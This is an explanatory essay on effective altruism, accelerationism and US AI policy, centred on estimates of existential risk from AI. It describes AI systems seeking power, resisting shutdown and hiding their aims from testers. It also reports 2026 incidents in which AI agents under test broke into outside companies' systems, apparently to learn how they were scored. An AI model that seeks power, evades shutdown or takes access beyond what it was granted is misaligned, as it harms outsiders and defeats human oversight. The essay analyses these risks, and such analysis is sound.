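# Effective altruist views of AI risk and national AI policy

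## Effective altruism, accelerationism and the aim of national AI leadership

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how time and money can do the most good. It began in the late 2000s among philosophers at Oxford and a few people in American finance who wanted charitable giving to save more lives. During the next decade, many members also took up the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Accelerationism is the view that developers should build AI as fast as they can because delay does more harm than good. National AI leadership is the policy aim of keeping one's own country ahead of its rivals in AI capability, chips and market share. The United States has pursued that aim openly since January 2025, and in September 2026 the Trump administration named EA as an opponent of it.

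### Charity and the drowning child

Effective altruism takes its moral premise from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In late 1971 nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, and Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, asked what people in rich countries owed them. He proposed that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter little compared with a death. Singer pointed out that this principle applies however far away the person in need is, and however many others could help but do not, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as the child in the pond. He concluded that people ought to give the money they spend on clothes to look well dressed to famine relief, and that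 such giving, which his society called charity, was a duty.

He expected readers to find this too demanding. He answered that people's usual judgments don't affect whether the argument is sound, so a critic must either reject the principle or find the faulty step. The principle requires people to give but doesn't specify where, and the movement's first organisations grew out of that question.

GiveWell's *Our Story* describes eight friends in the finance industry who tried to compare charities in their spare time. They found that useful information was rarely public, and private foundations refused to share theirs. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former colleagues to do the research full-time. The gaps between charities were very large. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website,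 insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one.

At Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, a society for people willing to pledge part of their income, usually a tenth, to cost-effective charities. The society says it launched in November 2009 and had 64 members within a year. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* dates the movement's name to 2012, when members of the society and of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

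### How effective altruists rank causes

Once donors could compare one malaria charity with another, some of them wanted to compare malaria itself with factory farming, pandemics or climate change. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving devised a test for this, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the numerical version. It has three factors. Scale is the good that would follow from solving the whole problem. Solvability, or tractability, is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort. Neglectedness measures how little effort the problem receives now. Multiplied together, they give the quantity that a donor wants to know:

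good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel. Neglectedness matters because returns diminish as a field grows. The first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, and a million dollars enlarges a $10 million field by 10% but a $10 billion field by 0.01%.

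Because problems can differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores each criterion on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, and adds the scores. A problem that receives $100 billion a year worldwide gets 0 for neglectedness, and one that receives $100 million gets 6, a thousandfold advantage. Scale is harder to score because benefits come in different kinds, so 80,000 Hours treats the entries in each row below as equally valuable.

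| Scale score | Cut in the risk of human extinction | Years of healthy life saved, per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | Eliminate extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | Cure cancer |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | Eliminate land use restrictions in major US cities |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | Identify all risky asteroids |

Anyone who accepts the second row thinks that cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of one percent is worth as much as a cure for cancer. This equivalence, which determines most of the ranking, is a judgement about how much future people count. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between columns extremely uncertain, says that its choice of yardsticks is no longer fully up to date, and warns that a person can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. Solvability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires a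 forecast. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, 80,000 Hours scored risks from AI over a thousand times higher than health in developing countries in 2016, on its baseline assumptions. Readers who disagreed could take a quiz and change the assumptions.

### From malaria nets to artificial intelligence

That score depended on extending Singer's impartiality from space to time. Many effective altruists reasoned that if living far away does not weaken a child's claim to help, living far in the future does not either. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. In an October 2026 explainer, AFP traced this shift to philosophers in the movement, such as MacAskill, who had begun to think about humanity's future as worries about AI grew.

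The number of people who could live in the future then changes the calculation. Suppose that ten billion people live in each of the next ten thousand centuries. Extinction now would prevent a hundred trillion lives. Lowering its probability by one in a million would therefore be worth a hundred million lives in expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Saving that many people with bednets, at $5,500 per life, would cost $550 billion. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, had argued for a similar standard, in which an action is judged by whether it raises or lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

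The reasoning so far also applies to other risks that effective altruists work on, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom made the case for focusing on AI in his best-selling *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A system far more capable than its makers might therefore pursue aims they never intended, and nobody could correct it, which writers on the subject call loss of control. To prevent this, researchers would have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers or users intend. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord compared natural and man-made dangers and judged AI the largest over the coming century.

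AI risk also scored well on neglectedness. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that even now only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, compared with hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, who work to make AI more powerful.

Some members of the movement reasoned step by step from bed nets to AI, but others started with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and an online community of "rationalists", who try to reason explicitly from evidence and probabilities, grew up around his writing. AFP describes the rationalist and effective altruist movements as overlapping heavily in membership and ideas. According to Wikipedia's article on effective altruism, charity evaluators, the Oxford pledgers and the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety, began to come together in the second half of the 2000s, before the movement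 had a name.

Critics of the ranking usually object to its arithmetic. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist that the Hindustan Times republished, credits the movement with its charitable record and with predicting rapid progress in AI. It objects that nobody can really do sums involving trillions of uncertain lives, that even a small chance of extinction will outweigh the needs of people alive today, and that someone who claims to act for all future people may come to disregard the rights of a neighbour. On the last point, *Effective altruism in depth* rejects "ends justify the means" reasoning and asks for high standards of honesty, though this doesn't guarantee that people in the movement will act accordingly.

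The complaint about small chances is strong against anyone who would divert money from malaria on a one-in-a-billion guess, but much weaker against someone who thinks the danger is large and near. About eight billion people are alive now, so lowering the chance that AI kills them all by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. A person can therefore put AI first without being a longtermist if the probability of such a catastrophe is high enough, and much of the dispute is about how high it is.

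### Who is an effective altruist

AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the effective altruism movement has no leader or spokesperson. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but does not direct it. *Effective altruism in depth* defines a participant as anyone who applies the principles to find better ways of helping others, whatever cause they choose. This definition would include many people who have never heard the term "effective altruism".

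Surveys give a rough picture of those who do use it. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite the 2024 EA Survey, in which 70 percent of respondents leaned left and 4.5 percent leaned right, 68.8 percent were men, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32.4. Nobody has a membership list to check the sample against, and less committed people probably answer less often.

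The 2024 respondents were more divided over causes than the movement's public image suggests. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70 percent rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 36.6 percent to near-term work for people, 35.0 percent to longtermist causes and 24.3 percent to near-term work for animals. Those most engaged in the movement gave more to longtermist causes (38.9 percent) and less to near-term work for people (29.6 percent). Global health dominated the early surveys, from 2015 on. Only AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings since the survey first included them.

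Some members disliked the growing focus on existential risk. In its report on the 2019 survey, the research group Rethink Priorities noted that Singer had cautioned against letting existential risk become the movement's public face, because this could keep effective altruism from becoming a broad-based movement. He nonetheless defended the movement in a 2026 Spanish-language column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He presented the fear of AI as the concern of some members, while others work on poverty and animal suffering, and recalled that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had raised the danger in the 1950s.

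Many people fear AI for reasons that did not come from effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, became worried while working in the field. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had once expected machines to take thirty to fifty years to overtake human intelligence, but now thought it might happen much sooner. Bengio changed his mind about the danger in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

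Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is harder to classify. AFP writes that he is considered a key figure in the movement's early days, but he says he is not part of it. He once shared a home with Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, who is married to Dario's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, found that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist, though Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement.

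Opponents often identify people as effective altruists by their associations. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a partisan student paper, links AI safety advocates to the movement through past employers, accounts on an online forum and political donations that coincide with other people's. Such evidence can show that two people moved in the same circles, but not what either of them believes, and by this standard almost anyone who has worked on AI safety would be an effective altruist. Below, the term applies only to people who call themselves effective altruists or whom a reliable source describes that way.

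### Accelerationism

The opposing camp chose its name partly as a joke about effective altruism. In 2022 a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter began to call their outlook "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The best known of them posted as Beff Jezos, and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. These writers held that life and civilisation grow by capturing and using energy, that artificial intelligence continues this process, and that open competition will handle a new technology better than any central authority could. They professed no special loyalty to biological humans as the carriers of intelligence, a position that most people who want faster AI would find odd.

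The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a more conventional argument for accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that technology is the main source of growth, and that growth is the main source of human welfare. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and many other causes, so whoever slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. He called such deaths a form of murder, and listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposed.

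Effective altruists ought to recognise the claim behind this rhetoric, which is that a life lost because a medicine came late counts as much as a life lost in an accident. Many in the movement want technology to move faster in fields other than AI. People inspired by effective altruism founded 1DaySooner, which promotes trials that deliberately infect volunteers so that researchers can test vaccines sooner. Effective altruists also helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic, which, according to The Economist, probably sped AI up by adding competitors. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI carries a risk so large and irreversible that the usual case for speed fails.

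In government, accelerationism takes the form of a presumption that officials should remove rules, permits and delays unless someone can show a concrete harm. Scribner reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", has argued in this spirit that groups with links to effective altruism are pushing for regulation that could handicap the United States against its competitors.

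### National AI leadership

Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July 2025 the White House followed it with an AI Action Plan, a programme of industrial policy (government action to build up a chosen industry through tools such as permits, energy supply, trade rules and lighter regulation). Officials usually give two reasons for wanting the lead. The first is competition with China. The administration argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them and the United States will lose military and economic power. The second is economic growth, on which stock market investors have already bet heavily; Nolan and Forlini report a concern that any slowdown in AI development could bring share prices down. Neither reason requires a belief that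 faster AI is good in itself. Because a lead is relative, a government can also protect it by slowing its rivals, for instance with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. Some effective altruists support such limits, but a thoroughgoing accelerationist has little reason to want them.

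## How effective altruists estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe

AI has never wiped out or disempowered humanity, so nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from past cases. An effective altruist who puts the chance at 10 percent is reporting a degree of belief, and would consider odds of nine to one against it fair. The usual method is to split the question into steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. Researchers have also asked people with good forecasting records the same question, and most of them gave much lower estimates.

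### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that its makers fail to align at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that AI accounts for roughly ten of the seventeen percentage points in Ord's total, so his claim that this century is unusually dangerous depends mostly on his judgement of AI.

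In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an 80,000 Hours interview about his book, Ord split his 10 percent estimate into two judgements. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20 percent chance that humanity would lose control of its future. For the second number, he reasoned that humans control what happens to orangutans because humans think, communicate and cooperate better, so a system that did these things better than humans would take that control from them.

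Neither number comes from a record of past events. Ord had better evidence for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and if natural causes had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of lasting this long would have been about one in 500 million. The natural risk must be far below 1 percent a century. This reasoning doesn't apply to a technology that did not exist during those centuries. Ord warned that his figures show only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 percent. The book mostly describes an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse, and Ord doesn't say exactly which of these the one-in-ten estimate covers.

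Four years later, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* described some changes that lowered the risk and others that raised it. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent, and they had no information about human values. Language models had since replaced them. These models are not agents unless someone turns them into agents, and they were trained on around a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another. Ord thought the remaining difficulty was getting the models to act on what they had learned about human values. But the race to build AI had also spread from a few research labs to the largest companies in the world, which gave everyone more reason to cut corners on safety. AI companies have since put a great deal of effort into turning language models into agents, so the shift to language models is less reassuring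 than it was.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's 20 percent is a single estimate for a long series of events. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the steps separately so that readers can disagree with a particular one. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He considered only catastrophes before 2070 so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

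The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith worries that an APS system with a faulty objective would have a reason to acquire power and keep it. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it.

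In the table, each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
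| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the second premise an 80 percent chance of being true because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for much of the work people want AI to do. Companies might still manage with collections of narrow systems that don't plan in this sense.

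The third premise is the hardest to judge. Developers train a system by selecting for good behaviour on tests, but they don't directly control or understand its objectives, so a system can pass the tests and still have the wrong ones. Carlsmith stayed below 50 percent because training hard against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot. A system would also need a particular set of incentives to hide its aims until deployment, and testers will be looking for this behaviour. The comparison in the premise matters too, because few buyers will want a dangerous system that looks dangerous.

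If developers face that temptation, Carlsmith thought some would probably give in, since they differ widely in caution and each would feel pressure from the others. He chose not to give the fourth premise a higher probability because he expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten people into action. He also saw a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human control.

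Some people would reject the sixth premise, even though it looks like a formality. They might include the founders of effective accelerationism and people who expect very intelligent machines to discover what is good. Carlsmith replies with the example of a chess program that plays to lose, which would not start playing to win just because someone made it more intelligent. He accepts that sharing power with AI may one day be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately.

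The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit all six premises. He left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI to seize power. When he tried the lowest and highest values he found plausible for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

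Many readers will now find 65 percent too low for the first premise. Setting it to 1 raises the product of the six premises to about 8 percent, or about 10 with the extra point or two. In May 2022, a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. Expecting AI to arrive earlier can't explain all of this rise, so he must also have grown more worried about a later step or about scenarios outside the six.

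### When such systems might arrive

Timelines, the field's term for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, affect the probability of the third premise as well as the first. Carlsmith gives the third premise 40 percent partly because he thinks fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Someone who expects APS systems within five years should therefore raise both numbers, so 8 percent is probably too low for that person even if the rest of the report is right.

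Carlsmith based his 65 percent partly on other work at Open Philanthropy, whose best-known investigation was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that could do the work of a human mind. Her estimates ranged from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up to all the computation evolution performed to produce brains. She then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly algorithms would improve and how much someone would pay, and used these to find the year when the training run would become affordable. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040. The model is now mainly of historical interest, because forecasters can measure what real systems do and extend the trend. Cotra told Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI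 company’s safety plan...*, that by 2050 the world may well be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers.

Forecasts made in 2026 still differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reported in April that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every four months. Its members expect AI to overtake human experts within years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) whom the institute surveys repeatedly over three years. In June 2026 the institute reported that the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, assuming it arrives before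 2100.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's question is about AI that does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI system could be dangerous long before it met that standard. Panellists are also forecasting when most of them will agree that such AI exists, so they are predicting their own judgments as well as progress in AI. The institute had already corrected an early report from the panel because it blurred this distinction. But differences in wording can't account for the full twenty years, and the later date leaves researchers several times as long to work on alignment.

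### Superforecasters against experts

Ord and Carlsmith each reported the view of one worried person. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what a larger and more varied group would think after a long debate. It recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general, and the rest were superforecasters. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded them for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers hoped, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, that experts would bring their knowledge and superforecasters their skill at prediction, and that the two groups would settle on good estimates.

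The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in a forecasting tournament gave a 20 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. In the tournament's full report, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although there was money for persuading others.

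Neither figure is directly comparable with Ord's 10 percent, because an existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Its probability should therefore be higher than that of extinction. Still, the superforecasters' estimate is low enough that anyone who trusts them should doubt Ord's.

Both groups' forecasts may be unreliable. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. One participant recalled that a single forecast took about 90 minutes, that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and that it was hard to feel any connection with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated topics. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. When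 the institute surveyed members of the public, those who estimated the chance of extinction as odds ("one in so many") gave figures about a million times lower than those who used percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less affected because they were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

Some of the tournament's questions had answers within three years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four questions, three about tests of language models and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad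 in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

The institute's data do not support trusting the experts more on extinction as well. Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and clean energy, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. People who forecast the short run well were as worried about the long run as the rest. Forecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year were close to the actual results on four out of five tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

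### Why the two sides did not converge

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and with AI as the only subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, half of them sceptics and half concerned about AI. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read, argued in writing and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

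At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, and many of those who had changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

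Timelines explain little of the disagreement between the two groups. Both gave a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would beat humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected AI to take much longer to go from beating people at most tasks to far exceeding them at everything, and thought it less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very capable system, and had more faith in society's response to the danger.

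The institute looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best it found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Most of the remaining gap came from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from how humans wiped out many large animals as they reached one continent after another.

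The two groups' estimates are closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics also found their own forecasts worryingly high. A 0.12 percent chance that eight billion people die amounts to almost ten million expected deaths, though it is a separate question how much weight such a small probability deserves.

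### Whether the numbers are too high or too low

A common complaint about Carlsmith's method is that it can produce almost any answer. People hesitate to give any uncertain claim more than 80 or 90 percent, so an argument tends to look weaker the more steps its author writes down. Ten steps at 80 percent each come to 11 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the "multiple stage fallacy". A related problem is that the probabilities are conditional. Someone judging the fifth premise is supposed to imagine a world in which the first four have come true, where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has stopped them. A reader who keeps picturing today's world will choose numbers that are too low. Small changes to the probabilities also have a large effect on the result. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40 to 60 percent and the fourth from 65 to 80 lifts the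 total from 5 percent to 14.

Carlsmith knew of these problems and tried two remedies. He restated the argument in three premises instead of six, and then reworded each premise to ask how likely things were to go well. He got about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each time, but admitted that this proves little because he already had the first set of numbers in mind. His better reply is that an argument with few steps can leave assumptions unstated. If a catastrophe requires several separate things to go wrong, a forecaster who estimates the overall chance directly may overlook some of them.

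The same arithmetic can also produce very high estimates. If survival needs five things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is only 33 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 67 percent. A reader of the institute's 2023 study pointed out that the concerned group put this argument first when it summarised its own position, and that the sceptics left it out when they summarised the concerned group's position. Whether someone arrives at 5 percent or 67 percent depends heavily on which outcome they assume is normal, and multiplying probabilities can't show which assumption is right.

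Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligent system with methods like today's, and they want a worldwide ban on building one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI companies grow their systems through training rather than designing them, so nobody chooses the systems' goals. They also argue that very few of the goals a superintelligent system might have involve keeping humans alive, and that people would get no second attempt after a failure. They would regard Carlsmith's 40 percent for the third premise as his main mistake. Ord's observation about language models partly answers their argument, since systems trained on human writing don't start from a random point among all possible goals, but a system can know what people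 value and still pursue something else.

Other critics think that 5 percent is far too high. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that effective altruists tend to give high probabilities on thin evidence, and that the dangers seem less likely after a close look at how they are supposed to happen. On AI, he doubts that systems could improve themselves explosively, because research generally gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. He also complains that Carlsmith explains at length why some power would be useful to an AI system, but says much less about why it would seek enough to disempower everyone.

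Thorstad has found a real weakness. Much of the argument depends on the step from "power is useful" to "this system will try to take all of it", and no historical data support that step. Climate change also fits his pattern. Ord reported in 2024 that scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming and that the worst emissions path now looked implausible, both of which lower the existential risk. Evidence about AI has been less reassuring. The forecasts that have come due so far erred mostly by underestimating AI's abilities, though abilities are only one part of the risk.

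Another reason to doubt these estimates is that the people who produce them were often already worried about AI. Among the tournament's experts, 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Carlsmith wrote that he and his friends and colleagues were "*heavily* selected" for concern about the subject, and that he had tried to allow for this but did not know how. A reader of the 2023 study added that the two sides had different things at stake, since the worried would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent.

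People who find an argument unconvincing seldom spend years studying it, so nearly every field that studies a danger attracts people who believe in the danger. This selection doesn't show that people worried about AI are wrong, but it does mean that agreement among effective altruists adds little evidence, since many of them learned the argument from one another. Superforecasters were also selected. They earned the title on questions that resolve within about two years, where predicting little change is usually right. This habit may mislead them if AI turns out to be an exception.

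Much of this comes from the lack of a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, which is where a good forecaster normally starts. No technology has caused human extinction, which suggests a very low probability, but less capable species have often died out after meeting more capable ones, which suggests a high one. Carlsmith thought the second comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled whether mice survive, and chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build.

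Another reader of the 2023 study concluded from this that sceptics can simply point to history, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which will take several steps. A critic replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. If an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their good judgement, its supporters should worry about it. This is a strong reason to give the superforecasters some weight. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' final figures is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by factors of a hundred, is about 1.5 percent.

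### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported that many agents had worked together, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them. That month, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

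Sceptics in the 2023 study had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and these incidents are such demonstrations. They support some steps of the argument better than others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworks Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, and separates the claim that some capable systems will develop goals in conflict with human ones from the claim that such systems will seek power to achieve them. The July incident supports the first claim fairly well, because the agents pursued an aim that their makers had not intended, in a way that harmed outsiders, at a company with strong reasons to prevent it. It supports the second only weakly. The agents gained access that nobody had granted them when they broke into a computer to learn about a test, but there is no sign that they sought lasting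 control over anyone, and OpenAI was able to contain them. The damage was also far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

The incidents are also the kind of early accident that Carlsmith hoped would prompt people to act before anything worse happened. Whether they raise or lower the overall risk therefore depends partly on how companies and governments respond.

As a rough calculation, suppose that an incident like this is twice as likely if Carlsmith's third premise is true as if it is false. His 40 percent for that premise should then rise to 57 percent, which takes his original total from about 5 percent to about 7. A sceptic who starts at 0.12 percent, and who thinks the incident is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, should move to 0.24 percent. To bring that sceptic up to the concerned group's 20 percent, the evidence would have to be about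 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. A break-in during a test, by agents trying to learn how the test is scored, is far weaker evidence than that, because it could easily happen in either case.

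## What a given risk implies about how fast to build

Two people who agree that advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe can still disagree about whether to slow down, because they may differ on how much a slower pace would lower that chance and what people would lose by waiting. Much of the answer depends on whether they count people who have not been born yet.

### Astronomical waste

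Effective altruists often start from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates what humanity loses for each year it delays settling other stars. Bostrom supposed that an average star could support ten billion people. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars, so every second of delay would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

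Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could delay expansion into space by decades at most. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of what extinction would lose. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth ten million years of delay, which is 1 percent of a billion years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined that phrase for the loss from delay, but writers now usually use it for the loss from extinction.

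He also described a "person-affecting" moral view, under which speed matters much more. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, and lives that never begin don't count as a loss. If fast progress might let people alive today live for centuries, someone with this view has to weigh the risk that those people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before that progress arrives.

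### The people who die during a delay

Bostrom returned to that view 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligent system could help to cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds such a system, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing it is also dangerous, and the patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

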